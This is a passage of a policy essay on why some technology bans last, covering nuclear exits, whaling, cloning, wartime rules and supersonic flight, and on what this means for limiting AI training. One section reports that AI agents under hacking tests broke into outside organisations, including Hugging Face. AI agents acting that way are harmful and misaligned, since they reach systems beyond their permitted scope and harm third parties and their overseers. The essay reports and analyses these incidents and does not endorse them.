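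Supporters of a restart have become more optimistic even as demolition continues. Radiant counted nine recoverable reactors in 2024. In a newer report, written with the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, it counts up to fourteen and says the option will stay open "for several years". One of Radiant's candidates is Philippsburg 2, whose owner blew up the cooling towers in 2020. Radiant expects rebuilding it to take 63 months and €4.4 billion, according to a paper of the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament. The number of recoverable reactors cannot really have risen during more than a year of demolition, so Radiant must have changed its criteria. A parliament that relied on such estimates could easily overestimate how much time it has.

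### Belgium stops dismantling, Switzerland finds no builder

Belgium has tried to stop this loss of capacity. Its letter of intent with Engie in April 2026 would suspend the planned dismantling of the five closed reactors while the two sides negotiate, as Turki reports. The suspension would not commit anyone to a restart, but it would keep K from rising while the government finds out whether any of the five can run again. In exchange, the state would take over plants that earn nothing and have staff it must pay.

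Switzerland still has four working reactors and people who know how to run them, but its newest plant, Leibstadt, started producing electricity in 1984. In its industry publication *Bulletin 2* (2026), Nuklearforum Schweiz celebrated parliament's June 2026 vote to lift the ban on new plants as a milestone. The utilities did not respond with plans to build one. Alpiq, which owns large shares in two plants, said the question "does not arise in the current environment". Axpo, which operates the Beznau plant, judged the political, regulatory and financial risks too great and said a single company could bear them only if the government were to "assume comprehensive risk" (Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*). It does not expect a new plant before 2050. It would consider small factory-made reactors only after another company had shown that they are profitable, and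 has ruled out being the first to build one.

Neither company named lost skill as the reason. The loss of skill may still add to the financial risk, because a builder without recent experience is more likely to run late and over budget. The Swiss ban on new plants can have caused only a small part of that loss, because it has been in force only since 2018 and the country had not started a reactor for decades before that.

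### Building after a long pause

Three European projects show what can happen when a country resumes building reactors after a pause. The cost figures come from Kremer and Marieni, and each pause is counted from the start of work on the country's previous reactor.

| Project | Pause | First estimate | Later estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamanville 3, France | About 17 years | €3.3 billion | €23.7 billion | 7.2 times |
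| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | About 30 years | €3 billion | €11 billion | 3.7 times |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | About 30 years | €19 billion | Over €50 billion | At least 2.6 times |

Companies in these countries had stopped ordering reactors even though no ban was in place, which suggests that a pause does the same damage whatever its cause. But the project that followed the shortest pause had the largest overrun, so the length of the pause cannot fully explain the overruns. The ratios also depend on how unrealistic the first estimates were.

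Wendler (2024), in *Zu teuer und zu langsam*, an article from the German nuclear industry, blames start-up difficulties in Western reactor building. That explanation suits the industry because it implies that the next plants will be cheaper. All three projects also used the same new French design, which makes it hard to separate the effects of an unfamiliar reactor from those of an inexperienced workforce.

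The two reactors China built at Taishan, during a large construction programme, each took about nine years. Reactors of the same design took almost eighteen years at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and about seventeen at Flamanville 3 in France. This supports the view that continuous practice matters, although Chinese builders also paid lower wages, worked under a different regulator and could learn from the mistakes already made in Finland and France. Political support for reactors has returned in the European Union, but *Back to the Future?* (Kustova and Quintana Cabrera, 2026) still calls expanding capacity "far from straightforward".

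### Vanished fleets and one new ship

In the early 1960s, about twenty whaling factory ships worked in the Antarctic each summer. British owners sold their last ones to Japan when they quit whaling. By the time the moratorium took effect, only Japan and the Soviet Union still sent commercial fleets there. Reviving the Antarctic hunt at its early-1960s scale would require new factory ships and catcher boats, as well as gunners and crews who can cut up a large whale before the meat spoils. Demand for whale meat is now too low for any company to raise the money for this.

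Japan nearly lost its offshore hunt in the same way. Its only factory ship, the *Nisshin Maru*, retired in 2023. The replacement, the *Kangei Maru*, cost about 7.5 billion yen (roughly $50 million) and first sailed in May 2024 with the help of the state loan. Without the new ship, Japan would have had only its small coastal boats, and the crew would have begun to lose their skills. The ship has the range to reach the Antarctic, though its owner says it has no plans to hunt there. By helping to pay for it, the government has kept K low for a business that might not have survived on its own. Keeping one ship is far cheaper than keeping a fleet of reactors, so a determined state with a modest budget can prevent this kind of decay.

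Loss of capacity hardly hindered the return to commercial whaling in Norway and Iceland. Norwegian whalers use fishing boats, which went on catching fish during the pause. Iceland's fin whaling company laid up its ships in 1989. In 2006 it took one of them out again, by then more than fifty years old, and killed seven fin whales that autumn. The company could still hunt after seventeen years because the equipment was simple and the company had kept it.

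### Skills that grow under a ban

Antarctica has never had a mining industry that could lose capacity or skill, and K may even be falling as companies gain experience in the Arctic. Russia has pumped oil from an ice-resistant platform in the Arctic since 2013, and icebreaking tankers have carried gas from its Yamal peninsula since 2017. Antarctic waters are deeper and more remote, so only some of this experience applies there.

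The skills needed for human cloning have grown under the bans instead of being lost. The bans leave fertility medicine and animal cloning free to develop, and both train people in the steps that a cloner would need. Embryologists routinely hold a human egg under a microscope and inject a single sperm with a fine needle, a technique first used successfully in the early 1990s. Companies clone dogs and horses for paying customers, and scientists have improved the cloning of monkeys.

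Some legal treatments come closer still to cloning. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children after moving the nuclear DNA from one fertilised egg into another, to prevent the mother from passing on a disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Moving a nucleus between cells is also the central step in cloning, although these children are not clones, because each has a genetic mother and father. In the same year Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon, aiming to help people who have no eggs of their own, put nuclei from skin cells into donated human eggs and made the eggs discard half their chromosomes so that sperm could fertilise them. About 9 per cent of the 82 eggs developed to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and the team found chromosomal abnormalities in these embryos.

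Better treatments of this kind would lower V − S for cloning because more infertile people could have genetically related children without it, so most infertile couples would have even less reason to want a clone. These treatments would also lower K, because more clinics would have the equipment and skilled staff. Someone who wanted a copy of a particular person would then find it easier to hire a competent team.

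## What a sample of survivors can and cannot show

The best-known technology bans are well known because they lasted. A researcher who asks what they have in common is selecting cases by their outcome. This leads to survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from restraints that lasted without counting those that failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments adopted 100 bans, 20 of them lasted, and 16 of those 20 followed a disaster. That alone doesn't show that disasters help bans last. If 64 of the 80 failed bans also followed a disaster, then disasters preceded 80 per cent of the bans in both groups, and a ban had a one in five chance of lasting with or without one. The table adds two other possibilities.

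| Failed bans that followed a disaster | Bans that lasted, after a disaster | Bans that lasted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 80 | 16 of 80 (20 per cent) | 4 of 20 (20 per cent) |
| 16 of 80 | 16 of 32 (50 per cent) | 4 of 68 (6 per cent) |
| 76 of 80 | 16 of 92 (17 per cent) | 4 of 8 (50 per cent) |

Someone who studied only the 20 survivors would find the same 16 disasters in every row, so they could not tell whether disasters help bans, harm them or make no difference.

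The reversed nuclear exits are some of the failures that a sample of survivors leaves out, but they all concern one technology. Restraints on weapons, biology and aircraft have also ended or come close to ending.

### Bombs from balloons

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which would have covered aeroplanes. According to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, the ban applied only in wars between its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined the war. The American delegate William Crozier argued that balloons were too inaccurate to be of military use and might kill people who had nothing to do with the war. But he expected them to improve and proposed limiting the ban to five years, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and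 the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026).

The ban expired on 4 September 1905. When governments met again in 1907, they had steerable airships, and France, Germany and Russia were building up fleets. *The Peace Convention*, a newspaper report from that August on Papers Past, gives the committee vote on renewal as thirty in favour and five against, with nine abstentions. France and Russia voted against, and Germany would agree only if everyone did.

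Twenty-seven of the 44 governments adopted a new declaration. Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* records that France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had all ratified the first ban. None of them joined the second. Britain and the United States did, when they had almost no military aircraft. The countries that kept the ban were therefore the ones that gave up the least by keeping it.

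The expiry date made the ban easy to escape, because an air power only had to decline to renew it. But a permanent ban might not have done much better. Any party could leave the 1899 declaration with a year's notice, and France's reason for voting against renewal in 1907 would also have been a reason to leave.

The 1907 declaration is formally still in force because it was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, according to *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, a page on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. In 1942 the American War Department announced that it would not observe the declaration. The declaration has never stopped an air raid, but a ranking by years in force alone would put it, at almost 117 years, far ahead of the Antarctic mining ban.

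### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rules had several features that supposedly make a restraint last. Under a naval treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before bringing the passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. When the rest of the treaty expired in 1936, the signatories restated this rule in a separate protocol with no time limit. lagen.nu lists 53 parties to the protocol, and Germany joined within weeks. The disastrous sinkings of the First World War had prompted the rule. Nearly 1,200 people died in one of them, the sinking of the liner *Lusitania*. A breach was also hard to hide, since ships went missing and survivors reached land.

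Germany abandoned the rule within months of going to war in 1939. The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war, as Admiral Chester Nimitz told the Nuremberg tribunal. At his trial there, the German admiral Karl Dönitz argued that aircraft had made it too dangerous for a submarine to stop and rescue anyone. The judges replied that a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship pass, according to the judgment reproduced by PHDN, a French history site. They found that Dönitz had violated the protocol, but did not base his sentence on that violation, because the British and American navies had done much the same.

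In the inequality, p was close to 1, but F was close to zero because both sides were breaking the rule, and V was a better chance of winning the war. The tribunal also refused to convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, which had orders to report submarines and, from October 1939, to ram them. The rule depended on a difference between merchant ships and warships that was by then disappearing.

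### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. No one had been hurt by such experiments. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied, although the letter had no legal force and many of them were eager to use the method. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Leading scientists backed the pause, but it had no inspectors or entrenchment, and the method it held back was valuable. Human insulin made this way was on sale by 1982.

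The United States stopped funding some gain-of-function research in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. The pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, but it did not apply to privately funded work. Officials could enforce the pause by withholding grants, and they could lift it without asking Congress. They lifted it in December 2017, once the health department had a procedure for reviewing such projects. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

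Both pauses ended when their organisers had the safety rules they wanted, so it would be unfair to call either a failure. The whaling moratorium was officially a pause too, but it continued after the commission had a safe way to set quotas. One difference is that the biologists and health officials who wanted their pauses to end could end them themselves, whereas the whaling states needed three quarters of the votes.

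### Supersonic flight over land

The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land is still in force, though the government has proposed to repeal it. An aircraft that flies faster than sound drags a shock wave across the ground, which people hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*. The physicist William Shurcliff founded a league against the boom in 1967, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the FAA imposed the ban in 1973.

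In 2026, on President Trump's instructions, the agency proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would allow any flight whose boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure on the ground. Concorde's boom added about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly eighteen times the proposed limit. The public could comment until 17 August 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The ban was still in force that autumn.

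The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land has lasted 53 years, longer than any of the nuclear exits. It had no founding disaster and no real moral taboo, and the FAA could have lifted it through ordinary rulemaking. But it cost the aviation industry little, since Concorde was expensive to run and only two airlines, both state-owned, ever flew it commercially. Violations would also be impossible to hide, because people on the ground would hear the boom.

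In 1973 the FAA said the reason for the ban was noise, not speed, and it permitted test flights partly so that future aircraft could show that they made no boom on the ground. If the new aircraft stay within the limit, the original reason no longer applies to them. Popular Science objects that the agency is acting before anyone has tested how communities respond to these aircraft.

### Two attempts at a longer list

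The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected far more cases. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. In an online comment, Maas said he had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. He rated the strength of each restraint and described the ratings as subjective.

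The essay's examples include much more than bans. Some are delays that nobody decided on, such as the flying shuttle, which reached weavers only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. In the deliberate cases, governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict.

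AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a stricter test for inclusion. A case qualifies only if the actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. Ethical objections and risks to distant strangers count, but a company dropping a product because it might lose money does not.

The group studied nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials, and by October 2023 it had also listed eleven cases it had not investigated, including airships, fracking and genetically modified crops. Its explanations differ by case, and for nuclear power it stresses local protests that grew into national movements.

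Both lists are good evidence that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, but they can't show how often, because that would require also counting the technologies people were tempted by and built. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming and asking around, then picks a promising one to study, so a famous restraint is more likely to be included than an obscure one. The lists also go out of date. The 2023 version dates Italy's nuclear restraint from 1987 "to present", but Italy's parliament voted in 2026 to return to nuclear power.

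### Technologies that left no trace

Maas stresses a bias in the opposite direction, which is that historians may undercount restraint. A new weapon is hard to overlook, but one that nobody built may be recorded only in a footnote or a classified file. *Technologies in Decline* also describes an "innovation bias" among technology researchers, who have mostly studied how new things emerge and seldom how societies give things up.

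Suppose again that 20 of 100 bans lasted, and that historians know about all 80 failures but only half of the successes. They would count 10 successes among 90 bans and put the success rate at 11 per cent instead of 20. This error makes restraint look rarer than it is, while survivorship bias misleads people about why restraints last, so a study can suffer from both without one cancelling out the other.

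People can also misread the reason for a restraint. Maas argues that when a government drops a technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that everyone would have raced for it if it had. This could be happening with Antarctic oil, where low value seems to explain much of the restraint.

But a researcher could just as well mistake a worse technology for a restrained one. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. The batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which would have put off most drivers anyway.

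### Counting the nuclear exits

There are enough nuclear exits for a simple survival count. The table follows each one from the first law or vote to give up nuclear power, or from the year a ban took effect, to the end of 2026. Italy counts as a single exit, despite its short-lived 2009 decision to return to nuclear power.

| Country | Start | Parliament or voters lifted it | Years in force | First new reactor after repeal |
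|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1990 | 1993 | 3 | 1995 |
| Switzerland | 2018 | Still standing | 8 so far | |
| Belgium | 2003 | 2025 | 22 | None |
| Taiwan | 2002 | 2026 | 24 | None |
| Germany | 2002 | Still standing | 24 so far | |
| Sweden | 1980 | 2010 | 30 | None |
| Italy | 1987 | 2026 | 39 | None |
| Denmark | 1985 | Still standing | 41 so far | |
| Austria | 1978 | Still standing | 48 so far | |

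Four of the nine still stand, but that figure treats Switzerland's eight years like Austria's 48. Statisticians correct for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which looks at each repeal and asks what share of the exits that had lasted that long survived it. All nine exits lasted three years, and eight of them outlived Ukraine's. Switzerland then drops out of the calculation, because nobody knows what will happen after its eighth year. Seven exits reached 22 years, and six survived when Belgium's ended. Repeating this for Taiwan, Sweden and Italy gives the estimated chance that an exit lasts forty years:

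8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.32

On this count, about a third of nuclear exits last forty years, and half end within thirty. If an exit ends only when a new reactor starts up, only Ukraine's has ended, and the estimate rises to 8/9, or 89 per cent. That figure overstates how long exits last, because a new reactor takes a decade or more to build. Belgium, Italy and Taiwan could not have started one up yet even if they had ordered it on the day of repeal. Sweden is more informative, since it has had sixteen years and has not built one.

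The results also depend heavily on how individual countries are classified. If the restraints in Italy and Taiwan are counted as still in force because neither country has a reactor running yet, the forty-year figure rises from 32 to 57 per cent. The list also omits countries such as Australia and Ireland, which ban nuclear power by law but never had a power reactor.

### What nine restraints can rule out

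A few cases can still prove that a feature is not necessary, because one clear example of a restraint that lasted without it is enough. The next table compares five restraints that are still in force with the four that ended.

| Restraint | Low cost to those it binds | Founding disaster | Hard to lift | Formal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Still standing* | | | | |
| Antarctic mining ban | Yes | Oil spills, in part | Yes | Yes |
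| Whaling moratorium | For most members | No | Yes | No agreed scheme |
| Reproductive cloning bans | For nearly everyone | No | No, in most countries | None that looks for clones |
| Austria's nuclear exit | Probably | No | Since 1999 | Not needed |
| Supersonic ban | Yes, until recently | No | No | Not needed |
| *Ended* | | | | |
| Balloon ban, 1899 | Only at first | No | Expired by itself | No |
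| Submarine rules, 1936 | No, in wartime | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recombinant DNA pause | No | No | No | No |
| Gain-of-function pause | Uncertain | Laboratory accidents | No | Through grants |

The supersonic ban lasted for decades without a founding disaster, a high voting threshold or formal inspection, so a restraint can evidently last without them. The submarine rules show that a disaster, wide membership and the lack of an expiry date are not enough to keep a restraint in force.

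It is harder to dismiss the explanation that restraints last when countries give up little by keeping them, because this is true to some degree of all five restraints that still stand. Geoengineering would be a counterexample if its benefits are anywhere near as large as AI Impacts estimates and a single country could gain enough of them. As with Japanese whaling, the test works only if what countries give up is measured beforehand.

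These cases cannot show which cause matters most. Suppose that five of the nine restraints had some feature, four of them among the five still standing and one among the four that ended. Even if the feature made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would appear in 21 of the 126 ways to distribute it, or one time in six. With eight such independent features, the chance that at least one would show a pattern this strong by luck is 1 − (5/6)⁸, or about 77 per cent.

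A fairer test would choose the bans before looking at what became of them. A researcher could, for example, list every technology ban or moratorium that national parliaments passed in the 1990s, record the features each had in its first year, and only then check which are still in force. The list would include many obscure laws that a collection of famous bans leaves out.

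## Which of these features artificial intelligence shares

How far the older bans are a guide to limits on artificial intelligence (AI) depends first on what people want to limit.

### What a limit would cover

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips until the model predicts the data well. The most capable systems, called frontier models, generally take the most computation to train. A cap on the largest training runs would leave existing models and most smaller ones legal. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, would forbid something companies are still trying to build. Hardly any politician proposes a ban on all AI, which would also take away translation software and spam filters.

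In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). On 2 December Sanders also demanded a pause on advanced AI, according to Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026).

Two days earlier, two leading American developers had asked for less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's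 *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers should prove their safeguards are good enough before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

### Money and military power

No company was earning anything from Antarctic minerals when states banned mining there, but AI companies already have large revenues. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. Such part-year figures are usually unaudited. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, although much of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and derivatives.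 OpenAI had filed confidentially for its own stock market listing, so investors had no comparable public accounts for it.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In 2023 Korzekwa put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. The two figures measure different things, but the temptation has clearly grown. The investment may also be partly a bubble. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their third-quarter results, and that only Microsoft still had positive cash flow. If the investment disappoints, V in the inequality will fall and a limit will become easier to accept.

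Existing fines are small by comparison. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate. Even if regulators were certain to detect a forbidden model, the developer could cover the fine if the model added profit equal to just 3 per cent of one year's revenue.

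A cap on training would cost less than these totals suggest, because customers could go on using existing models. For many tasks an older model is a good substitute, which makes S high. But V also depends on what rivals do, which was hardly true of whale meat. A common limit could cost each company much less than a voluntary one, because a company that stops alone loses customers to rivals that carry on. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and cites that cost as a reason for shared standards.

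An army with an older AI model is at a disadvantage against an enemy with a newer one. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits one use of AI but leaves both countries free to develop it. The United States will still restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Rules on use can fail when breaking them offers a better chance of winning a war, as happened with the submarine rules of 1936.

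### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. During the testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents had some of the features of a founding shock, since they were sudden and harmful and confirmed critics' predictions.

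They changed how the companies behaved. OpenAI paused some of its training. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October, Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access to its new models similar to what employees have. Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model until January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

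Congress had passed no law in response by early December. The incidents drew attention, and advocates had remedies ready, but no decision-maker with enough power had taken one up. Punto Informatico notes that the new Congress will have a Democratic majority but that Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

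Five months is too short to conclude that the break-ins will never lead to a law. Italians voted on nuclear power 18 months after Chernobyl, and the Antarctic mining ban came 30 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues against waiting for "another warning shot". Nuclear accidents give some support to this view, because they led to bans mainly in countries that got little of their power from reactors. If businesses and governments depend more on AI in 2030 than in 2026, a shock in 2030 may do less to restrict it than the same shock in 2026.

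### Disapproval without a taboo

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. In a poll of 2,000 American adults for the institute, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built, and only 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute had a position to promote, but a 2025 Pew survey also found far more Americans worried than excited about AI, 50 per cent against 10.

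These surveys came before the break-ins. Sanders, who is not a neutral source, says that during the 2026 midterm campaign voters "in every part of this country" responded well to policies against the advance of AI.

Public worry about AI is weaker than a taboo against building it. An embryologist who tried to clone a child would lose the respect of colleagues, while an engineer who trains a frontier model gains respect and earns a high salary. In July 2026 staff at AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei titled his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. People in the field can evidently call for a slower pace without becoming outcasts, but colleagues do not shun those who keep building. Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If so, professional approval depends on how people build AI rather than whether they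 build it.

Korzekwa thinks it may be too late for the kind of taboo that held back geoengineering, because that taboo kept scientists out of a field that barely existed. AI already has a large body of research and many people with careers in it. Much of the opposition is also conditional. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition could end once scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Many opponents of heritable gene editing would likewise allow it once it is safe. A company's persuasive safety case could weaken conditional opposition even if it later turned out to be wrong.

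### Promises that companies can take back

Who can lift a restraint matters as much as its terms, and AI companies can lift most of the present limits on AI themselves. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, without needing any outsider's agreement, and dropped that promise for cases in which it has no significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI also began its pauses at its own discretion and will decide when to end them.

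On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so as with Anthropic's pledge, a company that abandoned it would lose little except reputation.

The length of a restraint matters too. Suppose a company produced a new frontier model every four months. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 11 per cent, and a 90-day wait by up to 74 per cent. The company would have much more to gain by ignoring the longer wait, which is one reason Amodei wants a law.

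Draft treaties go much further. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above 10²², and track the chips needed for them. It would also restrict research that could make dangerous AI easier to build. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes banning superintelligence for twenty years.

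No government has adopted either text. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American text of the agreement says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could restrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* adds that Trump promised not to allow such regulation. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

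High voting thresholds protect the status quo, which for AI is the freedom to train models. The US Senate can approve a treaty only if two thirds of the members present vote for it, so 34 of its 100 senators could block one. The Sanders bill would need less support, but a later Congress could repeal it like any other law, as Belgium's parliament did with the country's nuclear phase-out.

### Visible data centres and copyable software

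The largest training runs are hard to hide. A widely used AI chip of 2023, Nvidia's H100, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. To finish a run of 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days, a developer would need

10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chips

The chips would each draw about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of about 400 megawatts, roughly as much as 330,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph a site of that size, and electricity companies know who buys the power. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a training run this large would still be easy to notice.

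Observers cannot tell what a data centre is being used for just by seeing it. Korzekwa points out that a centre training an AI model and one updating a search engine may be hard to tell apart. Antarctic inspectors have the same trouble telling what a seismic survey is for.

Researchers have proposed ways to check how AI chips are being used. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips could occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check those records against the training history the developer declares. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches to verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Baker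 and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the tools have not been built or tested against a determined cheat.

METR's researchers at Anthropic are closer to the observers on whaling ships. They are there at the company's invitation and cannot see what its competitors are doing. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It now publishes its perplexity scores over time, but this helps only if rivals do the same and someone can check the numbers.

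Verification becomes much harder once training is finished. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Phillips reports that on 1 December 2026 Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an Amazon model with 1.1 trillion weights that people may download, modify and build into commercial products. At one byte per weight, Ergo fits on a portable hard drive. Amazon could not recall the downloaded copies even if it stopped offering the file.

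### Why a ban would become harder to keep

A nuclear exit gets harder to reverse as plants and skills disappear, but the opposite would probably happen under a cap on AI training. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after three years a training run would achieve what used to take

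2^(36/8) ≈ 23 times as much computation

The estimate is uncertain. The researchers' range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives anything from about 6 to 150 times.

To keep out the same models after three years, the treaty would have to cut its cap from 10²⁴ calculations to about 4.4 × 10²². The draft treaty exempts groups of up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring. Sixteen chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, but could perform 4.4 × 10²² in 80 days. Inspectors would therefore have to go from watching large data centres to looking for equipment that fits in a cupboard.

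The decline may be slower than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement appears only in very large training runs, so small ones have gained less. A ban would also slow the search for better algorithms, but only if it lasted for years, as investors and researchers moved to other fields. Even then, people who own few chips can still come up with clever ideas.

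Openly released models add to the problem because anyone who downloads a capable one can improve it without paying for the original training. Sixteen H100 chips have just enough memory to run a model of Ergo's size at one byte per weight. A later ban could stop new releases, but violators could start from the best model already in circulation.

A cap on training would also do little to raise K, the cost of starting again. The data centres would keep serving existing models to customers, so engineers would keep their skills and the chips would be ready for a new training run within days. Mint reports that Anthropic has promised about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. A company with commitments that large has to find some use for the chips and will press for permission to train on them.

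K could rise if a ban also covered the chips. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The chips wear out or become outdated within several years. If governments closed the production lines, rebuilding them would take years and require skills that few people have. But the same chips run the AI services that a cap is supposed to leave legal, so banning the chips would come close to banning all advanced AI.

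### Who would defend a limit, and what it would exempt

Like the alliance against cloning, supporters of limits on AI come from across the political spectrum. Signatories of the 2025 statement ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. Such a group is hard to dismiss as partisan, but it may split over details. Casar wants a permanent ban, while Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute response to speeches at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing but asked for practical solutions.

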